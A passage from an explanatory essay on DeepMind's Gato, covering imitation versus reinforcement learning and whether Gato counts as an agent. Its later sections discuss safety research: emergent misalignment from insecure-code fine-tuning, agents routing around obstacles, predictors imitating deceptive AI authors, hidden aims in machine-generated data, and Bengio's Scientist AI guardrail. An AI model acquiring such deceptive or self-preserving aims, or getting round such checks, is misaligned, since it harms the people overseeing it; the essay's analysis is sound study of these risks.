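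The effect has limits. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attribute to less variety in those games. Averaging can't correct a mistake that most players make, or discover a strategy that nobody uses. It also helps only when the recorded people share a goal. If most recorded drivers turn towards the office and some towards the gym, a model that chooses the most probable turn will consistently head for the office, without driving any better than they did.

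Gato was less likely to do better than its data than a model trained on the games of thousands of chess players. Its recordings for each Atari game came from one kind of agent, whose mistakes may have been more alike than the chess players' mistakes. Gato also chose its actions by sampling at random from its predictions, so it reproduced the less common mistakes too.

### Predicting how an agent learns

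Reed and colleagues removed most of the experts' early, unskilled play from Gato's data. Later in 2022, Laskin and colleagues introduced Algorithm Distillation, a method that keeps such play in the training data, in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*.

The researchers first had a reinforcement learning algorithm learn many separate tasks, and recorded its training on each one from the first clumsy episode to the last skilled one. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from several episodes of this history, including the rewards. Because the agent improves over the recorded episodes, the model can predict its next action well only by taking into account what the agent has learned from earlier ones.

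One test used a dark room, a 9-by-9 grid with an invisible goal. The player knew only its own position and had 20 steps per episode. In a room with a new goal, the trained transformer wandered at first. After it found the goal, it went there more directly in later episodes, although its weights stayed fixed. The researchers had similar success with a task that requires finding a key and then a door, and with a simulated 3D maze seen through camera images.

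They also trained a model, which they compare to Gato, on expert episodes alone, and it did not improve in this way. An expert has already learned where the goal is, so its recordings contain almost no searching and no examples of learning from failure. The model that did improve needed a context of about two to four episodes to learn well, while Gato's context window held only about three seconds of Atari.

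The transformer could also learn in fewer episodes than the algorithm it imitated. Removing every second episode from a history leaves the same improvement in half as many episodes, and a model trained on such histories can learn to improve in larger steps. The model then does better than its data by learning faster, although its final skill may be no higher.

The tests of Algorithm Distillation were small, and the new tasks closely resembled the old ones. The method also depends on reinforcement learning to produce the histories. *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, a survey by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2022), groups it with attempts to combine sequence prediction and ordinary reinforcement learning, and lists Gato separately among methods for generalisation. Still, Algorithm Distillation shows that prediction can teach a model to improve by trial and error if the recordings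 contain that process.

### Gato's architecture as a planner

*A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* comes closest to testing what Gato might have done with a different training target. The weights of its planning model can be used as a policy or as a simulator.

At each step, a simple planner generates many random action sequences and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted total reward.

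For the hardest test of generalisation, the researchers generated simulated bodies with different numbers of limbs and joints, all of which had to move forward at a set speed. They trained the model on recordings from 1,000 or 10,000 of these bodies and tested it on ten new ones, without fine-tuning. The planner, with 362 million parameters, earned about half of the maximum return.

When the researchers used the same weights as a behavioural clone, they found no significant generalisation to the new bodies, even though the clone began each episode with a record of optimal behaviour on the body being tested. Poor data or too small a network can't easily explain this failure, because a clone trained on a single body earned about 80% of the maximum on that body.

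The researchers suggest that physics is easier to generalise than good behaviour. Some of the bodies move best by walking like a centipede and others by rolling, so two similar bodies may need completely different actions even though a push on a joint affects both similarly. The planner's random trials may also keep it from getting stuck in a series of wrong predictions.

Planning can also be used to pursue a goal that is absent from the recordings. The researchers trained a model on recordings of experts making a simulated figure walk and run, then gave the planner a reward for standing. The planner did about as well as it did with a model trained on experts at standing. Cloning the walking and running recordings would not have trained a model to make the figure stand still.

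A humanoid with 67 measurements was too complex for planning by random trials. The researchers instead had the model propose actions by imitating its data, added some noise, and used the same model to predict which variation would work best. This worked better than either imitation alone or random planning. The model's weights evidently contained enough information to improve on the actions it imitated, once a program used its predictions to compare alternatives.

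These results depended on suitable data. After training on 80 other simulated environments, the model could not control a cart and pole until it was fine-tuned, but fine-tuning took only a hundredth to a thousandth as much data as training the same kind of model from scratch. This benefit disappeared with sparse data and more complex target environments. The planner was also slow. The version with 77 million parameters predicted about 500 tokens per second on one processor core, and in extreme cases a single step could take tens of seconds, far too long to control a robot in real time.

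### What developers add after prediction

Developers of well-known recent agents have mostly kept prediction as the first stage of training and then added practice with rewards. SIMA 2, an agent that Google DeepMind presented in November 2025, follows instructions in 3D video games. It receives images from the screen and acts through keyboard and mouse commands. DeepMind built it on Gemini, a model already trained on large amounts of text and images, and trained it further on recordings of people playing.

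SIMA 2 then practised in games on its own. A Gemini model proposed tasks and estimated how well each attempt had gone, and the researchers trained the agent further on this experience. According to DeepMind's own report, *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent learned new skills in an unfamiliar game without further human demonstrations. It could improve through successes that no person had recorded, unlike a system that copies better players. But because the rewards were another model's estimates, the agent could also learn from attempts that the model had wrongly judged successful.

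Language models show the contribution of reinforcement learning more clearly, because developers can test the same model before and after it. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes starting with a model trained to predict text and giving it problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. Training then makes answers more or less probable according to

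$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, a correct answer gets a weight of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. In the version trained without any example solutions between the two stages, accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

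Kimi K2, a model for work with software tools that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, was trained in a similar way. Moonshot reports training it first on 15.5 trillion tokens of text, then on demonstrations of tool use, many of them machine-generated, and finally by reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. In the last stage, the model learns from the results of its own actions, including mistakes that do not appear in the demonstrations.

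Robotics has begun to combine these methods too. Physical Intelligence's $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (2025) learns first from demonstrations, then from its own attempts and from human corrections made while it works. A separate network estimates whether each action made success more likely than expected. The policy receives this estimate as an input during training, and at run time the program sets that input to indicate a good action. This is close to return conditioning, but the label compares an action with the expected result instead of recording the final outcome. The company reports that the method more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate.

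Some newer systems have no such stage. The robot policies that Yu and colleagues tested in 2026, for example, learned their actions from demonstrations alone. Reinforcement learning also doesn't guarantee general skill. SimpleVLA-RL had been improved by it, but still did very badly on Xiao and colleagues' new tasks.

Researchers also dispute how much reinforcement learning adds to a language model. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each problem. The versions trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. This suggests that the extra training mostly raised the probability of good answers the models could already produce.

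That difference still matters a great deal for an agent. A predictor that finds the right answer 5% of the time has a 99% chance of finding it at least once in 100 attempts, but someone has to recognise it, and an agent that deletes the wrong file or drops a glass may not get another attempt. Reinforcement learning needs some early successes to reward, and a network with random weights would almost never produce a correct proof or a working program. Training the network on prediction first provides those successes, and reinforcement learning then makes them reliable.

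Prediction alone is therefore enough only in a limited sense. It can produce an agent that works, and with varied recordings, a better way of choosing among its predictions, or a planner, that agent can do things the experts it learned from did not. But the planner has to be given a goal, and the recordings need to contain the relevant experience. The developers' results show that feedback from the model's own actions is a practical way to supply what recordings of other agents leave out. They don't prove that reinforcement learning is necessary, since nobody has shown what a much larger predictor with better data could do.

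## Was Gato a tool or an agent?

Gato can use the same weights to caption a photograph and to move a robot arm 20 times a second. People who disagreed about whether it was an agent often had different definitions in mind, and Gato meets some of those definitions but not others.

### Who carries out the output

Karnofsky's two programs differ only in whether the last step displays an action or executes it. By that criterion, Gato is a tool when a person reads its caption and an agent when a program sends its torques to the motors. The label depends on what the network is connected to. The captioning system would also become an agent if a program used its captions to delete every photograph described as blurry.

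Karnofsky also thought that a programmer could nearly always choose the version that displays an action instead of taking it. For the robot arm, this choice is impractical because a person would have to approve 400 commands, each a short list of numbers, in one 20-second attempt. Karnofsky's tool also displays what would probably happen, but Gato never learned to predict observations. It could show only how likely an expert was to choose each torque, which would give the person almost no basis for a decision. Realistically, a person can decide only whether to start the attempt.

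Machine learning researchers use a looser definition. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. In reinforcement learning, the agent is the part of the program that chooses the actions. Gato qualifies when it controls a robot arm, so the title Reed and colleagues chose is unremarkable in their field. But a thermostat and a program that presses Atari buttons at random also qualify. Even the captioner qualifies if its reader counts as part of the environment.

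*Gato's Generalisation* finds no evidence that Gato is an agent "in a strict sense", and warns that words like "agent" have several connotations. This is compatible with the textbook definition, which identifies the part of a system that acts, because Sourbut was asking whether that part pursues any goals.

### Whether goals help predict its behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for this in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We can predict a chess program's moves from its electronics or its code, but it is usually much easier to assume that it wants to win and will find good moves. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He thought that if we can predict a system's behaviour reliably and in detail this way, there is nothing further to discover about whether it really has beliefs and desires.

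The prediction has to add to what we already know. Dennett's counterexample is a lectern. We could correctly predict that it will stay where it is by describing it as wanting to, but we already knew that it wouldn't move.

Assuming that Gato has a goal helps to some extent in predicting its block stacking. Someone who assumes that the arm is trying to put the red block on the blue one will expect it to reach for the red block, wherever it is, and to end with a stack. With unfamiliar shapes, Gato stacked the blocks about half the time, far more often than random movement would.

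Gato's captions are harder to explain with the intentional stance. Gato wrote three captions for one picture of a man, and each had him holding something different. If Gato wanted to describe the picture truthfully, the captions should roughly agree. Assuming that it draws at random from likely captions predicts the differences better.

Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned Dennett's idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They explain a system's behaviour either as that of a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as that of an agent, which does whatever best serves some goal. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each explanation.

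Take the example of a locked door with a gap in the wall beside it. Suppose a system that copies experts would fetch the key 90% of the time, because the experts always did, and a system that wants to get through quickly would do so only 10% of the time. If we start out undecided and watch it fetch the key, the probability that it is pursuing the goal falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 10\%$$

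and after a second such trip it is about 1%. In a room without a gap, both explanations predict that the system fetches the key, so watching it tells us nothing. Most of Gato's published scores come from rooms without a gap, so to speak. They measure performance on tasks where copying an expert and pursuing the expert's goal lead to the same actions.

### Whether the policy would differ if its actions had other effects

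Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), mostly at DeepMind, proposed a stricter test in *Discovering Agents*. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In one of their examples, someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

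The Atari equivalent is to swap the "up" and "down" buttons in Pong. In Gato's recordings, pressing "up" always raised the paddle. After the swap, Gato would still press "up" when the ball was above the paddle. The paddle would move down, away from the ball, and Gato would keep pressing "up" until the paddle reached the bottom of the screen. A person would notice within a few seconds and start pressing the other button.

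The result depends on which part of the process we test:

| What we test | Does the policy change after the swap? |
|---|---|
| Gato's finished weights | No |
| Gato's training, repeated on the same recordings | No |
| A finished Atari expert | Probably not |
| An expert's training, repeated on the altered console | Yes |
| The whole process, with new experts and new recordings | Yes |

Gato's training fails because it never involves the console. Write $f$ for the rule by which actions change the world and $r$ for the reward. Then an expert's policy, the recordings and Gato's policy are

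$$\pi_E = \text{RL}(f, r), \qquad D = \text{Record}(\pi_E, f, r), \qquad \pi_G = \text{Clone}(D)$$

The effects of actions influence $\pi_G$ only through the recordings $D$. If someone swapped the buttons on every console after $D$ was recorded, training would still produce the same Gato.

The recordings include $r$ because Reed and colleagues filtered out low-scoring episodes, and this filter responds to consequences. With an altered console, different episodes would have scored well, and the filter would have kept those instead. So the researchers contributed a little of the adaptation. For BabyAI, people contributed all of it, since a programmer wrote the expert by hand.

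The third row of the table surprised me most. Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning in general, that the training process is an agent but the finished policy usually isn't, because it no longer adapts. By this test, Gato after training is in the same position as the systems it copied. Copying and learning from reward differ in how they produce the policy.

The Control Suite tasks with randomised bodies may be an exception, since the same torque had different effects in different episodes. If the experts adjusted their movements after observing how a body responded, Gato could have learned to adjust too. Reed and colleagues don't report testing this. Gato failed to adapt to new environments from a prompt, which suggests that any such ability was narrow.

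However, a network with frozen weights can pass this test. In Laskin and colleagues' dark room, moving the goal changes which actions earn a reward, and their transformer changed its behaviour to match. Unlike Gato, it had been trained on recordings of agents as they adapted.

### Can agency be borrowed?

Gato's behaviour looked purposeful because it imitated experts whose training had selected actions for their results. If the arm drops a block and reaches for it again, this response works because some earlier system tried many responses and kept the useful ones. In this sense Gato's agency came from those earlier systems, much as a thermostat's comes from its designer.

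People, like Gato, get many of their abilities from elsewhere, inheriting reflexes that evolution selected and learning most of their skills from others. But they can also revise those skills, as when someone who learned to drive from an instructor adapts to a car with unfamiliar brakes. Gato had no means of revising the skills it was given.

Gato's borrowed agency, which comes from imitating experts, works as long as conditions stay as they were when those experts learned. It can then be very effective, and someone watching Gato control a robot arm may be unable to tell it from an agent that learned the task itself. When conditions change, it typically fails by repeating an action that used to work.

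Sourbut disliked that one rather human-sounding name, "Gato", could refer to a technique, a training method, an architecture or a set of trained weights. Whether Gato is an agent by the causal test depends on which of these someone means, and on whether they include the experts.

The distinction affects which safety failures to expect. A robot that repeats a mistaken movement can break someone's hand. But if a person blocks its way or cuts its power, it will not look for another route unless the experts it learned from did so in similar situations. The classic worry that agents will find unforeseen ways around whatever is stopping them applies to a system that adapts to the effects of its own actions.

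### What the paper warned about

In a section on the wider effects of generalist agents, Reed and colleagues warned that a physical body could lead people to treat such a system as human and trust it too much when it malfunctions, and that bad actors could exploit it. They thought technical safety might become harder when one agent operates many different bodies, and suggested extending to generalist agents some methods for aligning language models with human values. They added that well-intentioned designers could still cause harm through circumstances they had not foreseen.

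Their most distinctive warning was that skills could transfer where they shouldn't. Researchers usually want skills to carry over between domains, but a robot near people should not pick up fighting from an arcade game. Gato itself gave little cause for this concern. When Reed and colleagues fine-tuned it on the Atari game Boxing, its earlier training didn't help it play.

The concern has since become more realistic. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Better transfer between domains makes a generalist more useful, but it also makes bad behavior learned in one domain harder to keep out of others.

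A reader on LessWrong asked what part DeepMind's safety team had played in the paper. Rohin Shah, of that team, replied that as far as he knew it had played no particular role in the review. He thought writing safety sections for every paper that might be progress towards AGI would be a poor use of the team's time, and he didn't consider Gato particularly dangerous in that respect. He also said that DeepMind usually kept weights and code private for the mundane reason that its software was hard for outsiders to use. His judgement of Gato seems right to me, given how little it could do outside its training tasks.

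### One generalist or many services

Three years before Gato, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questioned the assumption that very capable AI would be a single agent with goals, like an idealised human decision maker. Drexler expected AI research to keep producing systems for particular tasks, and he called the result comprehensive AI services.

Shah's 2019 summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* defines a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task using bounded resources and time. A superhuman translator would be a service, even if it needed to know a lot about history and engineering. One of the services would build new services on request, so the collection could handle any task even though no single service could.

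Drexler draws the line in a different place from Karnofsky. In the discussion below the summary, Shah explains that services can be agents in the sense of acting in the real world, and gives factory robots as an example. Drexler wanted to avoid a system that pursues a long-term goal and can learn to do anything that serves it. By his standard, Gato's robot arm provides a service, because it has one task and 20 seconds to do it.

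Wei Dai, another commenter, asked why someone couldn't simply connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give both access to the internet. If the planner was asked to cure cancer, having to finish within an hour would not stop it from proposing something terrible. Shah agreed that the limits on the planner would not prevent a harmful plan, but he thought the arrangement was still safer than a single opaque agent, because people could read the plan before it was carried out. That advantage depends on people actually reading the plans, and they often stop checking, like the system administrator who gradually let reliable programs act alone.

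When Gato came out, Shah wrote that he was not very interested in "generic agents" that do everything with one network, at least for judging when dangerous systems might arrive. He expected separate networks for separate jobs, each using the others as tools, to be far more economically useful.

Shah held this view, which resembles Drexler's, only for the medium term. In his summary, he had already disagreed with Drexler about the long run. In computer vision and language processing, one network trained on the whole problem had eventually outperformed systems that people assembled from parts, and he expected the same elsewhere. In the discussion of Gato, he said that assembled systems are the first to work for a task of a given difficulty. With enough data, computing power and network capacity, a single network overtakes them, and by then people are assembling systems for harder tasks.

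On this view, Gato was uninteresting because it did worse than specialists on most tasks without making up for it elsewhere. Shah said he would have been interested if a person could draw an arrow on an image to show a robot what to do and the robot did it, because combining vision and control would then have produced something that the separate systems probably couldn't do.

Another commenter asked Shah whether he was worried about a robot controller with the knowledge of a model trained on the web. Such a system might learn the difficult Atari game Montezuma's Revenge very quickly, because it would already know what keys and ropes are for, and it could use the same knowledge to carry out a malicious command. Shah agreed that systems linking language, vision and robotics would come eventually, but he didn't think Gato had brought them much closer.

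On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader took Gato's weak transfer as slight evidence for a future of AI services, which the reader thought would be less dangerous. Gwern instead called Gato strong evidence for single general systems, because the old problems with training on many tasks had mostly disappeared. He compared it with GPT-1, which had set almost no records without training for a specific task, and GPT-2, which had often lost to specialised systems, though the approach had won as the models grew. He also asked sarcastically whether Adept, a start-up that planned to train large transformers on how people use software, would now return its investors' money because a far smaller model had failed to beat specialists.

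Gwern has largely been right about language. People now use the same general models to translate, summarise and write code, where Drexler had expected separate systems. Drexler acknowledged this in 2023. He added that a general model can still fill a narrow role, and that developers routinely adapt such models to particular tasks.

Robotics looks more like a compromise. Yu and colleagues joined a vision-language model to a separate action network, and SIMA 2 relied on a Gemini model to set and judge its practice tasks. Both systems combine separate parts, as Shah expected, but their main parts are general models, as Gwern expected.

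The argument over Gato combined two questions that Shah had separated in 2019: whether a system consists of distinct parts whose communication people can inspect, and whether it pursues long-term goals. Gato was a single opaque network without long-term goals. Conversely, a system made of a planner, a memory and a set of tools can pursue a goal for weeks, even if each part is a bounded service. The number of networks in a system is therefore a poor guide to how much control people have over it.

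### Keeping a predictor from becoming an agent

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) took the hopeful side of this question in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They suggest thinking of a language model as a predictor of what text we would find in the world, given a description of the circumstances. A user gets useful work from it by describing circumstances in which useful text would appear. For example, if the description says that a careful expert wrote the following analysis, the model predicts what such an expert would write.

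The causal test helps explain the appeal. Training on a fixed collection of text does not reward a model for any effects its predictions might have on people, because the text does not change in response. The same insensitivity to consequences would send Gato's paddle to the bottom of the screen. This insensitivity is a weakness in a game, but it would remove one important reason for a very capable predictor to manipulate people.

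The main danger Hubinger and colleagues describe is that the text a model predicts might come from an agent. A predictor without goals would still reproduce the words of a system that has goals, including any meant to mislead the reader.

A calculation shows how easily this could happen. Suppose the model expects AI systems to write 1% of future research papers. A user asks for a paper so good that 10% of the AI-written papers would match it, but only one in 100,000 of those by people. The probability that the model is now predicting an AI author is

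$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.1}{0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times 0.00001} \approx 99\%$$

If the user asks for something that 1% of human papers achieve, the probability is only about 9%. Asking for an outstanding result changes which author the model predicts, just as asking for a return of 5 made Decision Transformer predict a gambler.

Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend describing circumstances in which a human author is likely, and not asking for much more than people could do. They present this as a way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from a model, so it would not be a permanent solution. They also discuss self-fulfilling predictions. If a forecast that a bank will fail causes its customers to withdraw their money, both "it will fail" and "it will survive" could prove accurate, and accuracy alone does not favor the harmless one.

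Gato was an easy case by these standards. Its researchers knew which agents they had recorded, and an Atari expert has no aims beyond the game. Nobody can be as sure of this for a model trained on the web, which now contains a lot of AI-written text. Machine-generated demonstrations, like those used to train Kimi K2, carry a similar risk. If the system that produced them had a hidden aim, the model trained on them could acquire it without being rewarded for it.

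A more practical objection is that few developers leave their models as predictors. They add reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the consequences of its output. Hubinger and colleagues consider whether a model fine-tuned this way might still act as a predictor, given a more specific description of the author. That may be true after light fine-tuning, but it becomes harder to believe as the training gets longer and the tasks reward finding new strategies.

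Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to avoid imitation altogether. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that a system trained to imitate or please people could acquire aims such as self-preservation, and the ability to deceive. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without acting in the world. Its first part generates theories about how the data came about, and its second uses these theories to work out the probability of an answer. In the usual Bayesian form, with $T$ for a theory, that is

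$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{data}) = \sum_T P(T \mid \text{data})\, P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, T)$$

Keeping several theories matters when a mistake would be serious. Suppose a theory with a 90% probability implies that a robot's next movement is harmless, and another with a 10% probability implies that the movement has a 50% chance of injuring someone. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would approve the movement. Weighting both theories by their probabilities gives a 5% chance of injury, and most people would want the robot to stop.

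Bengio and colleagues propose using the system as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action causes harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate was too high. They expect others to build agents regardless of the risks, so they don't rely on everyone choosing the safer design. In June 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

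In later accounts of the project, he has emphasised the difference between the fact that someone wrote a sentence and the claim that the sentence is true. An ordinary language model learns to produce the sentence as its author would. A Scientist AI would treat the sentence as an observation to explain, possibly by the author's wish to persuade. Applied to Gato's recordings, such a system would answer questions about why the expert moved left and what would have happened otherwise, whereas Gato could only imitate the move.

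One objection is that a person can turn a Scientist AI into an agent. A short program could repeatedly query it for the action most likely to achieve some goal and carry out that action. The planner in *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* did much the same on a small scale, with a network that only predicted how simulated bodies would move. The better a Scientist AI understood the world, the more capable the resulting agent would be. Non-agentic training would protect against unintended goals, but people could still supply bad ones.

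Gwern's older arguments for agents also apply, since users want results and a scientist learns partly by choosing experiments. A Scientist AI could recommend experiments, but it would have to wait for people to carry them out.

The 2025 paper is a research plan and reports no trained system that could compete with ordinary agents. A guardrail for a robot like Gato's would also have to meet the speed requirement that kept Gato small. It would have 50 milliseconds to check each command, unless it checked a longer series of movements in advance. It would need to predict the effects of the robot's movements accurately enough that false alarms did not keep stopping the arm.
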